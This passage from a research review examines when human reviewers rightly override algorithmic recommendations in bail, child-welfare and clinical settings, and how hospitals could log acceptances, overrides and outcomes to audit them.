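| Release on a signature | Yes | 613 | 70 (11%) |

In a randomised comparison, the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in about 24 percent of cases when she saw it and 30 percent when she did not. Most of her overrides were therefore probably decisions she would have made anyway, and seeing the recommendation changed her decision in only about one case in 18.

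Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were right. The trial could establish this even though nobody knows how the people on cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment gave both halves about the same share of people who would offend if released that way. If the recommendations had helped the judge spot them, fewer people would have been released on a signature and gone on to offend in the half where she saw the recommendations. If the recommendations had spared more harmless people from cash bail, more people in that half would have been released on a signature and stayed out of trouble. The researchers found no clear difference in either number.

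The judge also appeared to do better than the tool would have done alone, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who did not need it. This comparison depends on how bad needless cash bail is relative to a missed court date or a new violent crime. For missed court dates, the data clearly show that the judge did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they show this if a new violent crime is no more than about three times as bad as needless cash bail. Many people would put that ratio far higher, and the data then do not clearly show whether the judge or the tool did better. The data do not clearly show that the tool did better at any ratio.

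This result may not contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendations unchanged, and these called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent when the judge decided without them. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from where officials set the tool's cut-off. If the cut-off is too strict, a tool can rank defendants accurately by risk and still give bad advice, and a reviewer who overrides it towards leniency can be right without being better at predicting who will offend.

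### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether an allegation of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county gave them a screening tool in August 2016 and later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores.

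The tool predicts two things for each child in a call: whether the authorities will place the child outside the home, and whether somebody will call about the child again. It converts both predictions to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child. The rules for overriding it are lopsided:

- A worker may investigate any call, however low the score.
- A worker may also decline to investigate, unless a child's placement score is 18 or more.
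- In that case the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

The law requires an investigation of some calls, such as those about sexual abuse, regardless of their score. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded these calls because the workers had no choice.

Workers took the tool seriously. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. After its introduction, they investigated 71 percent of the calls that a correctly working tool would have labelled mandatory, up from 58 percent.

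However, the workers did not always follow the software. The fault often made it read a family's history as zero, so some scores came out too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. They also declined to investigate 34 percent of all calls with a mandatory label, and 43 percent of those that had the label only because of the fault.

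De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several likely reasons. Workers heard the call and could still open the county's records, which showed the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so new staff who have only worked with a score might do less well. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether an explanation would have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the records.

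The evidence has limits. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the software should have calculated, even if it was accurate about the child. The recalculated scores could also reflect details that changed after the decision, such as who the suspected abuser was, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to matter little. Workers could also have responded well without noticing a fault, because someone who reads the file and largely ignores the score will seem to correct it whenever the file points to the right decision.

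The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. But 57 percent of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory still led to an investigation. Workers may have had good reasons of their own for some of these, but in others the label or the need for approval probably led them to investigate.

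Overrides can also favour some groups over others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. They found no comparable pattern in Allegheny County. Investigations of calls that warranted the mandatory label rose for both black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

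### People, systems and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the system, but adding a person tended to lower the system's performance when the system was better.

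Newer medical evidence is more favourable to AI assistance, partly because the test is easier to pass. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, compares clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, and most of its comparisons don't include the AI working alone. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. In a trial of colonoscopy, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40 to 55 percent. In these tasks the software marks a spot for the doctor to check. False alarms do less damage because checking a spot is much quicker than searching the whole image.

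Physicians diagnosing from a written case have no such quick check. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4. According to the October review, physicians with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians who used it gained little from its better performance.

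Training may narrow that gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 58 physicians who had learned to use a language model. Those who could consult one scored 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those with conventional resources. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the assisted physicians. Together with Qazi and colleagues' results, this suggests that training can help physicians use good advice without helping them spot bad advice.

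The effects are smaller in court. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which limits both the benefits and the harms that people expect from them.

Some doctors now draw a stronger conclusion from the same pattern. In an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people, it is also better than people working with AI. That is a fair summary of averages, but an average can include a minority who do better, like the skilled tenth of bail judges.

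### Why the results differ

If a reviewer forms her own opinion on every case and overrides the system whenever she disagrees, the final decisions are the ones she would have made without it. Her overrides therefore improve on accepting every recommendation only if she is more accurate than the system. This explains much of the disagreement about whether people are right to override.

Suppose a person makes the right yes-or-no decision 75 percent of the time, a system does so 85 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 325 of 1,000 cases, and the person will be right in about 113 of those, or 35 percent. To improve on the system, she has to override it selectively. If she has information the system lacks in 50 of the disagreements, is right in 45 of them, and overrides only those 50, the number of right decisions rises from 850 to 890, more than either would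 make alone.

Private information helps most when the reviewer can tell which cases it bears on. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and an accurate file, and both bore directly on what the score had got wrong. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had only the image that the system had supposedly read too. Extra information can also mislead, as it did when judges read too much into an address. Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges would have done better if they had consistently applied their own usual rules to the facts the algorithm had.

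**Feedback** could teach reviewers which of their hunches to trust, but the feedback many of them get is sparse or distorted. A judge may hear about it when someone she released commits a violent crime, but she never finds out that someone she detained would have been harmless. Over the years she could learn to detain more people and feel that experience had proved her right. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had no feedback to learn from, because they were not told whether their answers were correct. Missing outcomes also make it hard for an organisation to measure anyone's override precision.

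Senior people do not seem to be reliably better at overriding. Experience helped radiologists when a suggestion was wrong, but good and bad judges did not differ in experience, and it made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. Confidence is also a poor guide to skill. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who overrode test-based recommendations more often ended up with worse hires, so an employer who gave the most discretion to the managers who used it most would have chosen the wrong people.

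**The system's accuracy** determines how many mistakes there are to find. If the system in the example improves from 85 to 95 percent and the reviewer's skill stays the same, they disagree in 275 cases and she is right in only about 38. Her precision drops from 35 to 14 percent, so she has to be more selective about overriding while getting less practice at finding errors.

People's own skills may also decline when they work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the cause was reliance on the software, a hospital that tested its doctors' ability to override when the system arrived would need to retest them a few years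 later.

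## How should acceptances and overrides be recorded?

A hospital can tell whether its staff override a score well only if it records what they saw, what they did and what happened to the patient. The same record lets an investigator reconstruct a decision and helps the hospital answer a patient who challenges it. Developers can also use it to find faults in the software, and managers to find faults in how staff use it.

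These purposes call for different information. A developer needs the data the software ran on, while a patient needs the reason for the decision and the name of someone who was entitled to make it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) holds that a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true, which nobody can establish from the record alone.

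### Why acceptances matter too

If an organisation logs only overrides because acceptances seem to need no explanation, it cannot tell whether a reviewer who accepted a recommendation checked it and agreed or accepted it without checking.

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine three clinicians who see the same sound recommendation to start a heart failure drug. The first checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. The second has never started the drug on his own and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts because she accepts 95 percent of what the software recommends. A simple count gives two responses for the recommendation and one against, but only the first clinician's response is good evidence about its quality.

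Real acceptances can be just as uninformative. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 medication alerts, 200 that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the alerts that physicians did not override were irrelevant, and a log of overrides would have omitted them. The study deliberately used drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so these figures do not describe alerts in general.

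At the invented hospital, leaving an unmarked patient without follow-up is also an acceptance. The log therefore needs an entry for each of the 900 unmarked patients, which the software can create automatically.

### What each field is for

The record should start with **the system version and inputs**, because both change. In Allegheny County, a copy of the data the screening tool received would have exposed its fault, but a copy of the family's file would not have. Investigators can also use saved inputs to run the software again with some of them removed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests removing test results from a patient's chart to learn which findings an AI agent relied on.

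The record should include **the output exactly as displayed**, which can differ from the output the software calculated. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes software that helps engineers work out what each sensor in a building measures. In its example, the two leading answers score 0.045 and 0.044, nearly a tie. The screen rescales these to 1.00 and 0.99, which an engineer might mistake for high confidence. An auditor who saw only the original scores could wrongly conclude that the engineer had ignored an obvious warning.

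Recording **the reviewer's own view before they see the output** makes it possible to measure the weight of advice. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a fixed order for accountants: record an estimate, see the AI system's output with its sources, check it, then write a conclusion. They warn that a wrong first estimate may itself become an anchor. Collecting first views also takes time, so a hospital could ask for them in a random tenth of cases, or about 100 per 1,000 discharges.

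**The action taken** needs more options than "accept" and "reject". Gaube and colleagues' list for air traffic controllers includes seeking verification, disabling a function and escalating the problem. **What was changed** should include the alternative the reviewer chose, since developers cannot tell from a rejection alone what the reviewer preferred.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes an open standard for recording work that people share with AI agents. The protocol stores the original draft, the exact edits and an optional flag for whether the reviewer refined the decision or replaced it. For example, a nurse who changes a home visit to a phone call may still agree that the patient needs help, while one who cancels follow-up does not. Many refinements would suggest that the software picks the right patients but the wrong service.

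**The reason** should distinguish a wrong recommendation from one that staff could not carry out. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types: the clinician knows something the software doesn't, disagrees on the same facts, lacks time or staff, must follow a local protocol, or lacks the skill to act on the advice. Only some of these types call for a change to the model. Reviewers should give the reason promptly, because people can invent a good one later. US courts reviewing government decisions are suspicious of after-the-fact reasons, and one of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

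**Which evidence the reviewer opened** and **how long they spent on it** give some indication of whether a review took place. As Akhtar and Freeman point out, a one-click approval does not record what the reviewer checked. A box labelled "I have reviewed the chart" adds little, because a hurried nurse can tick it without reading the chart. The medical record system's access log is better evidence. Time is harder to interpret, since an experienced nurse may need only ten seconds and a window may stay open while nobody is reading it.

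A job title is not enough to record **the reviewer's role and authority**, because authority can depend on the case. Under the table of rights above, the nurse may reject a recommendation only when the record shows a planned return. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) proposes recording the authority the person claimed, the policy that applied and any exceptions granted. The record of **any approval** also needs the approver's name and the times of the request and the answer, which would show, for example, that a nurse waited three hours for a physician.

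The outcome is known only after the decision, so the hospital should add it to the record without altering the original entry. Not all software preserves earlier entries. For example, Akhtar and Freeman's demonstration program overwrites an argument when somebody edits it a second time, a gap they acknowledge.

Staff cannot fill in all this by hand. Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds of data entry per recommendation intolerable for clinicians who handle dozens an hour. Ten seconds for each of 1,000 patients adds up to nearly three hours. Software can fill in most of the fields, so the reviewer enters only a first view in the sampled cases, an action, and a short reason for any override.

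### A record for one patient

In this hypothetical example, a nurse reviews a patient whom the software has flagged because he is due back for planned treatment. His case is among the tenth, chosen at random, in which the screen hides the score until the nurse enters her own initial judgment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version and inputs | Version 4.2; copy of the data used at 08:00, including "planned return" |
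| Output as displayed | "High risk" in red; "Suggested action: home visit" |
| Own view before seeing it | 10 percent risk of an unplanned return; no follow-up needed; entered at 10:14 |
| Action taken | Rejected at 10:16 |
| What changed | Ordinary care instead of a home visit |
| Reason | Recommendation wrong: "Next week's return is a booked infusion" |
| Evidence opened | Appointment list and medication list, from the access log |
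| Time spent | 95 seconds from display to decision |
| Role and authority | Ward nurse; may reject if the record shows a planned return |
| Approval | None needed |
| Outcome after 30 days | Came back on day 8 for the infusion; no unplanned return |

A program that counted every return as a readmission would class this override as a mistake because the patient came back, although the nurse was right about what mattered to the hospital. The outcome field therefore has to separate planned returns from unplanned ones, even if the model does not.

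### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty.

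A log could serve these purposes without containing the human decision. Suppose the vendor's log for the patient above read "08:00 score calculated, 10:14 score displayed, 10:16 screen closed". The log would be the same whether the nurse accepted the visit or cancelled it in a separate booking system. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a match, but not to include what they looked at or why they agreed.

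Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a bare list of actions cannot establish whether a person was able to intervene, because it does not show whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop the action. Janssen argues that an organisation without a fuller record will struggle to prove the human oversight that Article 14 requires, but does not claim that Article 12 requires such a record.

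Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, also treat logging and oversight as separate duties. Writing about AI agents that produce software, they call a transcript that never identifies the outcome it affected "only a pile of logs". A hospital has the same problem if the score, the override and the home visit are stored in three unconnected systems. A shared case number would link the records.

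Keeping records for six months allows enough time to learn whether a patient returned within 30 days, but someone may file a negligence claim years later. Keeping them longer exposes more private information. Shahid and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in encrypted storage and putting only references to it in permanent logs.

### Record designs from 2026

Several of these papers propose a complete record, and they differ mainly in which use of it they prioritise. *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) proposes a design for AI agents that work with maps and other spatial data, in which the record of a human authorisation includes the evidence the approver viewed.

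| Design | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Links each response to the patient's later outcome and the clinician's skill | No view recorded before the advice |
| Shahid and colleagues | Exact edits, with a flag for refined or replaced decisions | Cannot detect approval without reading |
| Akhtar and Freeman | Rejected arguments, and scores before and after review | The AI agent sets the starting scores for its own arguments |
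| Huang and colleagues | The reviewer's estimate before the AI system's output | A wrong first estimate may become an anchor |
| Brandes | What the decision does not establish, and how to challenge it | A false record can pass every automatic check |
| Papantoniou and Hilton | Approver's role and the evidence viewed | No trial with real users |

Singh and colleagues' record is probably the best starting point for an advisory system, because it covers accepted, modified and rejected recommendations and follows them to an outcome. It would need to add the reviewer's initial view and authority, both taken from the other designs. None of these papers tests whether keeping such records improves decisions.

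Technical safeguards solve only part of the problem. Kainan and Hershman use digital signatures to detect changes to a log, but a signature does not prove that the log is complete or true. Brandes found that the basic format check in his own system accepted a record whose claim, rule and challenge route were all empty. Stricter checks can catch empty fields but cannot distinguish a specific reason from a stock phrase.

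### What hospitals have learned from alert logs

Hospitals have logged overrides of medication alerts for years. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode about 53 percent of them. Reviewers judged about 53 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 12 percent for alerts about kidney function to 92 percent for alerts about allergies, so a hospital that tried to reduce all overrides equally would have discouraged many appropriate ones.

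Later studies have found similar or higher override rates. Singh and colleagues cite a review that found rates from 46 to 96 percent. In 2020, physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, or 92 percent (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

The reasons those physicians gave make the 92 percent hard to interpret. The most common were "Will monitor as recommended" (33 percent) and "Will adjust the dose as recommended" (27 percent). If these reasons are accurate, physicians were following the alert's advice in about 60 percent of the cases the hospital counted as overrides. But they may have picked whichever reason was quickest to select. The hospital could find out by linking each alert to the patient's later blood tests and dose changes.

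Written reasons can be uninformative too. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting a user's content or account. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform cited, and a stricter reading raised that to 24. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The law required the platforms to give clear and specific reasons, which suggests that a mandatory text box is not enough to produce a useful explanation.

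Poor alerts can also make the override log less useful as a warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. A very high override rate may therefore reflect bad alerts, careless physicians or both.

### When the override rate is close to zero

A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose staff at each of two hospitals override 10 of 1,000 recommendations, all correctly. The software made only those 10 mistakes at the first hospital but 140 at the second, where staff accepted the other 130 wrong recommendations. Both hospitals would report a 1 percent override rate and 100 percent override precision.

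An audit of acceptances would distinguish the two hospitals. In a random sample of 100 acceptances from each, the auditor would expect to find no mistakes at the first hospital and about 13 at the second. The auditor should judge each case without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision, because either could sway her. Even if she found no mistakes, the true error rate among acceptances could be as high as about 3 percent.

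A change in the override rate is often more informative than its level. If overrides double in the week after a software update, the hospital has good reason to investigate. It should also break the rate down by ward, type of patient and direction of override, because an average can hide a group for whom the software works badly.

### The outcome nobody sees

Even a complete log records only the outcome of the option that was chosen. If the software flags a patient and he stays well after a home visit, the software may have been wrong about him, or the visit may have kept him well.

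This can make good overrides look bad. In the earlier example, the physician withholds follow-up from 20 marked patients, and 5 of them return, or 25 percent. Of the other 80 patients, 25 would have returned without follow-up. If follow-up prevents a third of those returns, about 17 of the 80 return, or 21 percent.

| Marked patients | Would return with ordinary care | Actually return |
|---|---|---|
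| 20 without follow-up | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 with follow-up | 31 percent | 21 percent |

The physician chose patients with a lower risk than the rest, but the log contains only the last column, so a manager might conclude that she withheld help from the patients who needed it most.

Statistical methods can adjust for recorded differences between the groups, and Singh and colleagues consider them essential before anyone learns from outcomes. But physicians often override because of something the record does not contain, and these methods cannot adjust for that. The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. When two patients have equally strong claims on the last follow-up place, the hospital could draw lots and compare the results. It could also compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, who should be much alike apart from the mark. That would help it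 estimate the mark's effect, but not whether a particular override was right.

Retraining software on overrides can also teach it people's mistakes. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which proposes a log that pairs a system's suggestions with people's edits, treats disagreement as a proxy for the result of a review, not as a measure of correctness. Singh and colleagues give an example in which 35 of 50 primary care physicians reject a recommended drug because they are unsure how to start it. Software that treated those rejections as correct would learn to stop recommending a good treatment. There would then be no more overrides of that recommendation to learn from, and the falling override rate would look like progress. Developers can guard against this by giving less weight to overrides that stem from lack of skill and by testing recommendations the software has stopped making.

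### Reasons that leave out the software

A reviewer's stated reason may also omit the main influence on her decision. This happened in Anthropic's trial, where the analysts repeated an AI agent's arguments but rarely mentioned the agent. Asking for a longer explanation would probably not help. Recording the reviewer's initial view before she sees the advice shows whether she then moved towards it.

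A hospital can estimate the software's overall influence by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. If staff order the same follow-up either way, the software has little effect, even if their recorded reasons suggest otherwise. Hiding a useful warning could harm a patient, so this works best for low-stakes recommendations or before the hospital starts to rely on the software.

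### Targets and discipline

A manager who sees these figures may want to set a target. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an AI agent can move to a more independent mode only if its override rate is below a set maximum. The rule also requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents and a person's approval. Still, a team that wants its agent to qualify has a reason to leave small errors uncorrected or fix them outside the system, where nobody counts them.

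A minimum override rate would be no better, because staff could meet it by overriding at random, which does more harm than good when most recommendations are right. Managers should treat the override rate as a reason to review cases, and judge performance by auditing both accepted and overridden recommendations.

Keeping records can also change the behaviour they document. According to Brandes's account of *Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey of practitioners, most respondents who reported a change among people subject to record-keeping described it as positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. A nurse who fears blame has a similar reason to accept a doubtful recommendation or choose the safest-sounding code.

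A hospital could reduce that fear by showing line managers only the totals for each ward. The quality officer would see the individual records and examine acceptances and overrides at the same rate. The hospital cannot promise complete secrecy, because a harmed patient may need the record to challenge a decision. But it can write down in advance who may open a record that names a staff member, and for what purpose. It can also let staff see their own entries and add corrections without erasing the original.

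## Which designs help people override well?

A good design helps reviewers override more of the wrong recommendations without overriding more of the right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Many designs make people more or less willing to follow advice in general, so reducing over-reliance can easily increase under-reliance, and vice versa.

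Overall accuracy can hide poor override decisions. If software is right more often than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their results, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Explanations

Designers add explanations hoping that reviewers will spot faulty reasoning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right for 75 percent of the cars. Some participants saw only its verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

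| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| One verdict, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points because participants followed the system more. They would have reached 75 percent accuracy by accepting every recommendation. Override precision across all groups was only about 32 percent.

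Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from about 70 to 75 percent and made no clear difference to how often people caught mistakes. Showing the system's two separate verdicts was riskier. When the verdicts agreed, participants who could see them overrode 25 percent of wrong advice, while participants who could not see them overrode 37.5 percent. The researchers had made the system equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, so participants were wrongly treating agreement as evidence that the advice was right.

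Explanations are more useful when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, if a model gives "booked infusion next Tuesday" as the reason for its recommendation, a nurse can confirm it in the appointment list within seconds, while a chart of the model's 20 most important variables gives her much less to check.

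### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Depending on the forcing design, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

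When the system picked the wrong ingredient, forcing cut the share of people who agreed with it from 64 to 48 percent. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent who found it without AI.

Across all the questions, however, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57 percent) and without it (56 percent). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a rough calculation from these averages implies that forcing lowered success from about 72 to 67 percent when the suggestion was right. This suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice.

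Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and some benefited more than others. On the full task, people who enjoy effortful thinking answered correctly after bad advice 11 percent of the time with forcing, up from 2 percent without it. Among the others, the rise from 3 to 6 percent could have been chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. Answering first also did not help in the heart-sound experiment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other ways to discourage easy acceptance with 400 people, all of whom answered before seeing the advice. These are its results for difficult logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

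| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the argument but not the answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder improved both figures, and it added little reading time. It had no clear benefit in a second task, in which people estimated quantities, and people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Withholding the answer had a sharper trade-off in that second task. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people rejected 43 percent of bad advice instead of 15 percent, but followed only 67 percent of good advice instead of 91 percent.

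### Before or after the physician's own view

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI system's recommendation should protect them from anchoring on it, but it may also make them stick to a first mistake. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI system's analysis of each written case before giving their own, while the other answered first and could then revise.

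Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI system's analysis before doing their own, 82 percent when they saw it afterward, and 75 percent before any AI help. The AI system alone averaged 87 percent. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was designed to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI system's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second.

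This is evidence against making every reviewer answer before seeing the advice, but only when the advice is good. With a system this accurate, a physician who anchors on its answer will usually do well. The scores combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't be used to determine which order would help physicians catch more errors.

The trial also found that the physician's initial diagnoses anchored the software's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the software's list included all three of those diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it received them first, and 3 percent of the time when it did not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software finish its analysis before it receives the physician's diagnoses. A readmission score avoids this problem as long as the nurse's opinion is not one of its inputs.

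### The case for each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still centres on a recommendation, because the software explains only its own choice. Its alternative, "evaluative AI", sets out the evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to choose. They can use that evidence to argue against the software's recommendation, which is hard to do when the software gives only the case for it.

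Everett and colleagues' system combined its own diagnoses with the physician's, marked where they agreed and differed, and criticised each one. It raised physicians' scores more than ordinary GPT-4 did in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring and where scores barely rose. The new display may explain much of the larger gain, but the physicians in the later trial were also more used to AI. About 8 percent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

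Presenting arguments for and against an option gives users more to read and can make a weak option seem reasonable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a shorter version that shows supporting explanations when a user's trust is low and counter-explanations when it is high. The system would need to estimate trust well, since a counter-argument shown at the wrong moment could lead someone to abandon a right answer.

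### Traffic lights and warnings

The physicians in Qazi's earlier trial followed bad advice despite 20 hours of training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision would help. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

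Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and light were based on the average confidence of three AI models. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial, the light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100 percent, and orange in between.

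Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is one of the more promising results for any remedy. But the score combines results on flawed and sound recommendations, so the cues may have helped physicians catch errors, accept good advice or both. The cues also gave physicians new information, much like a second opinion from other models, so their value depends on how well those models detect errors.

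Suppose a light turns red when several models disagree about a recommendation and stays green when they agree. Of 1,000 recommendations, 150 are wrong, and the light turns red for 105 of those and for 85 of the 850 right ones. A physician who overrides every red recommendation is correct to do so 55 percent of the time and raises the number of right decisions from 850 to 870. If the light turns red for only 60 of the wrong recommendations and still for 85 of the right ones, overriding every red one lowers the total to 825. The worst errors may be those that all the models share, because the light would stay green.

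Simpler cues have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that emphasising this risk reduced the AI's influence in a simulated medical task. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the system's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while written explanations made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues also displayed the system's confidence, but this did not make people more accurate.

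### Letting people adjust the answer

Algorithm aversion often begins when people learn that an algorithm makes mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and paid them for accuracy. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. According to a summary of the research, also titled *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, this held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes.

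Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can reduce the average error even when the adjustments make those forecasts worse, because more people then use the algorithm. Suppose people's own forecasts miss by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 10. If 30 of 100 people use the algorithm, the average error is 17. If letting people make small adjustments persuades 70 to use it, and their adjustments raise its error to 11, the average error falls to 13.7.

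Letting staff adjust a recommendation within set limits helps more when they ignore a good system than when they already follow it too readily. A nurse who can move a score by only five points can't correct an 80 that should be a 10, and feeling in control may make her less likely to look for such an error.

### Choosing which cases need a person

A system can also save people's attention by giving advice on only some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 people making personal finance decisions. One group always received advice from the AI system, while the other received it on all but a randomly chosen set of decisions.

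Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, selective advice raised acceptance from 38 to 53 percent. They also found it less tiring to reconcile this advice with their own judgement. Among the other participants, acceptance fell from 73 to 68 percent, which could be due to chance. The experiment shows that selective advice can reduce under-reliance among confident users. It doesn't show whether selective advice helps anyone catch errors, because all the advice was sound.

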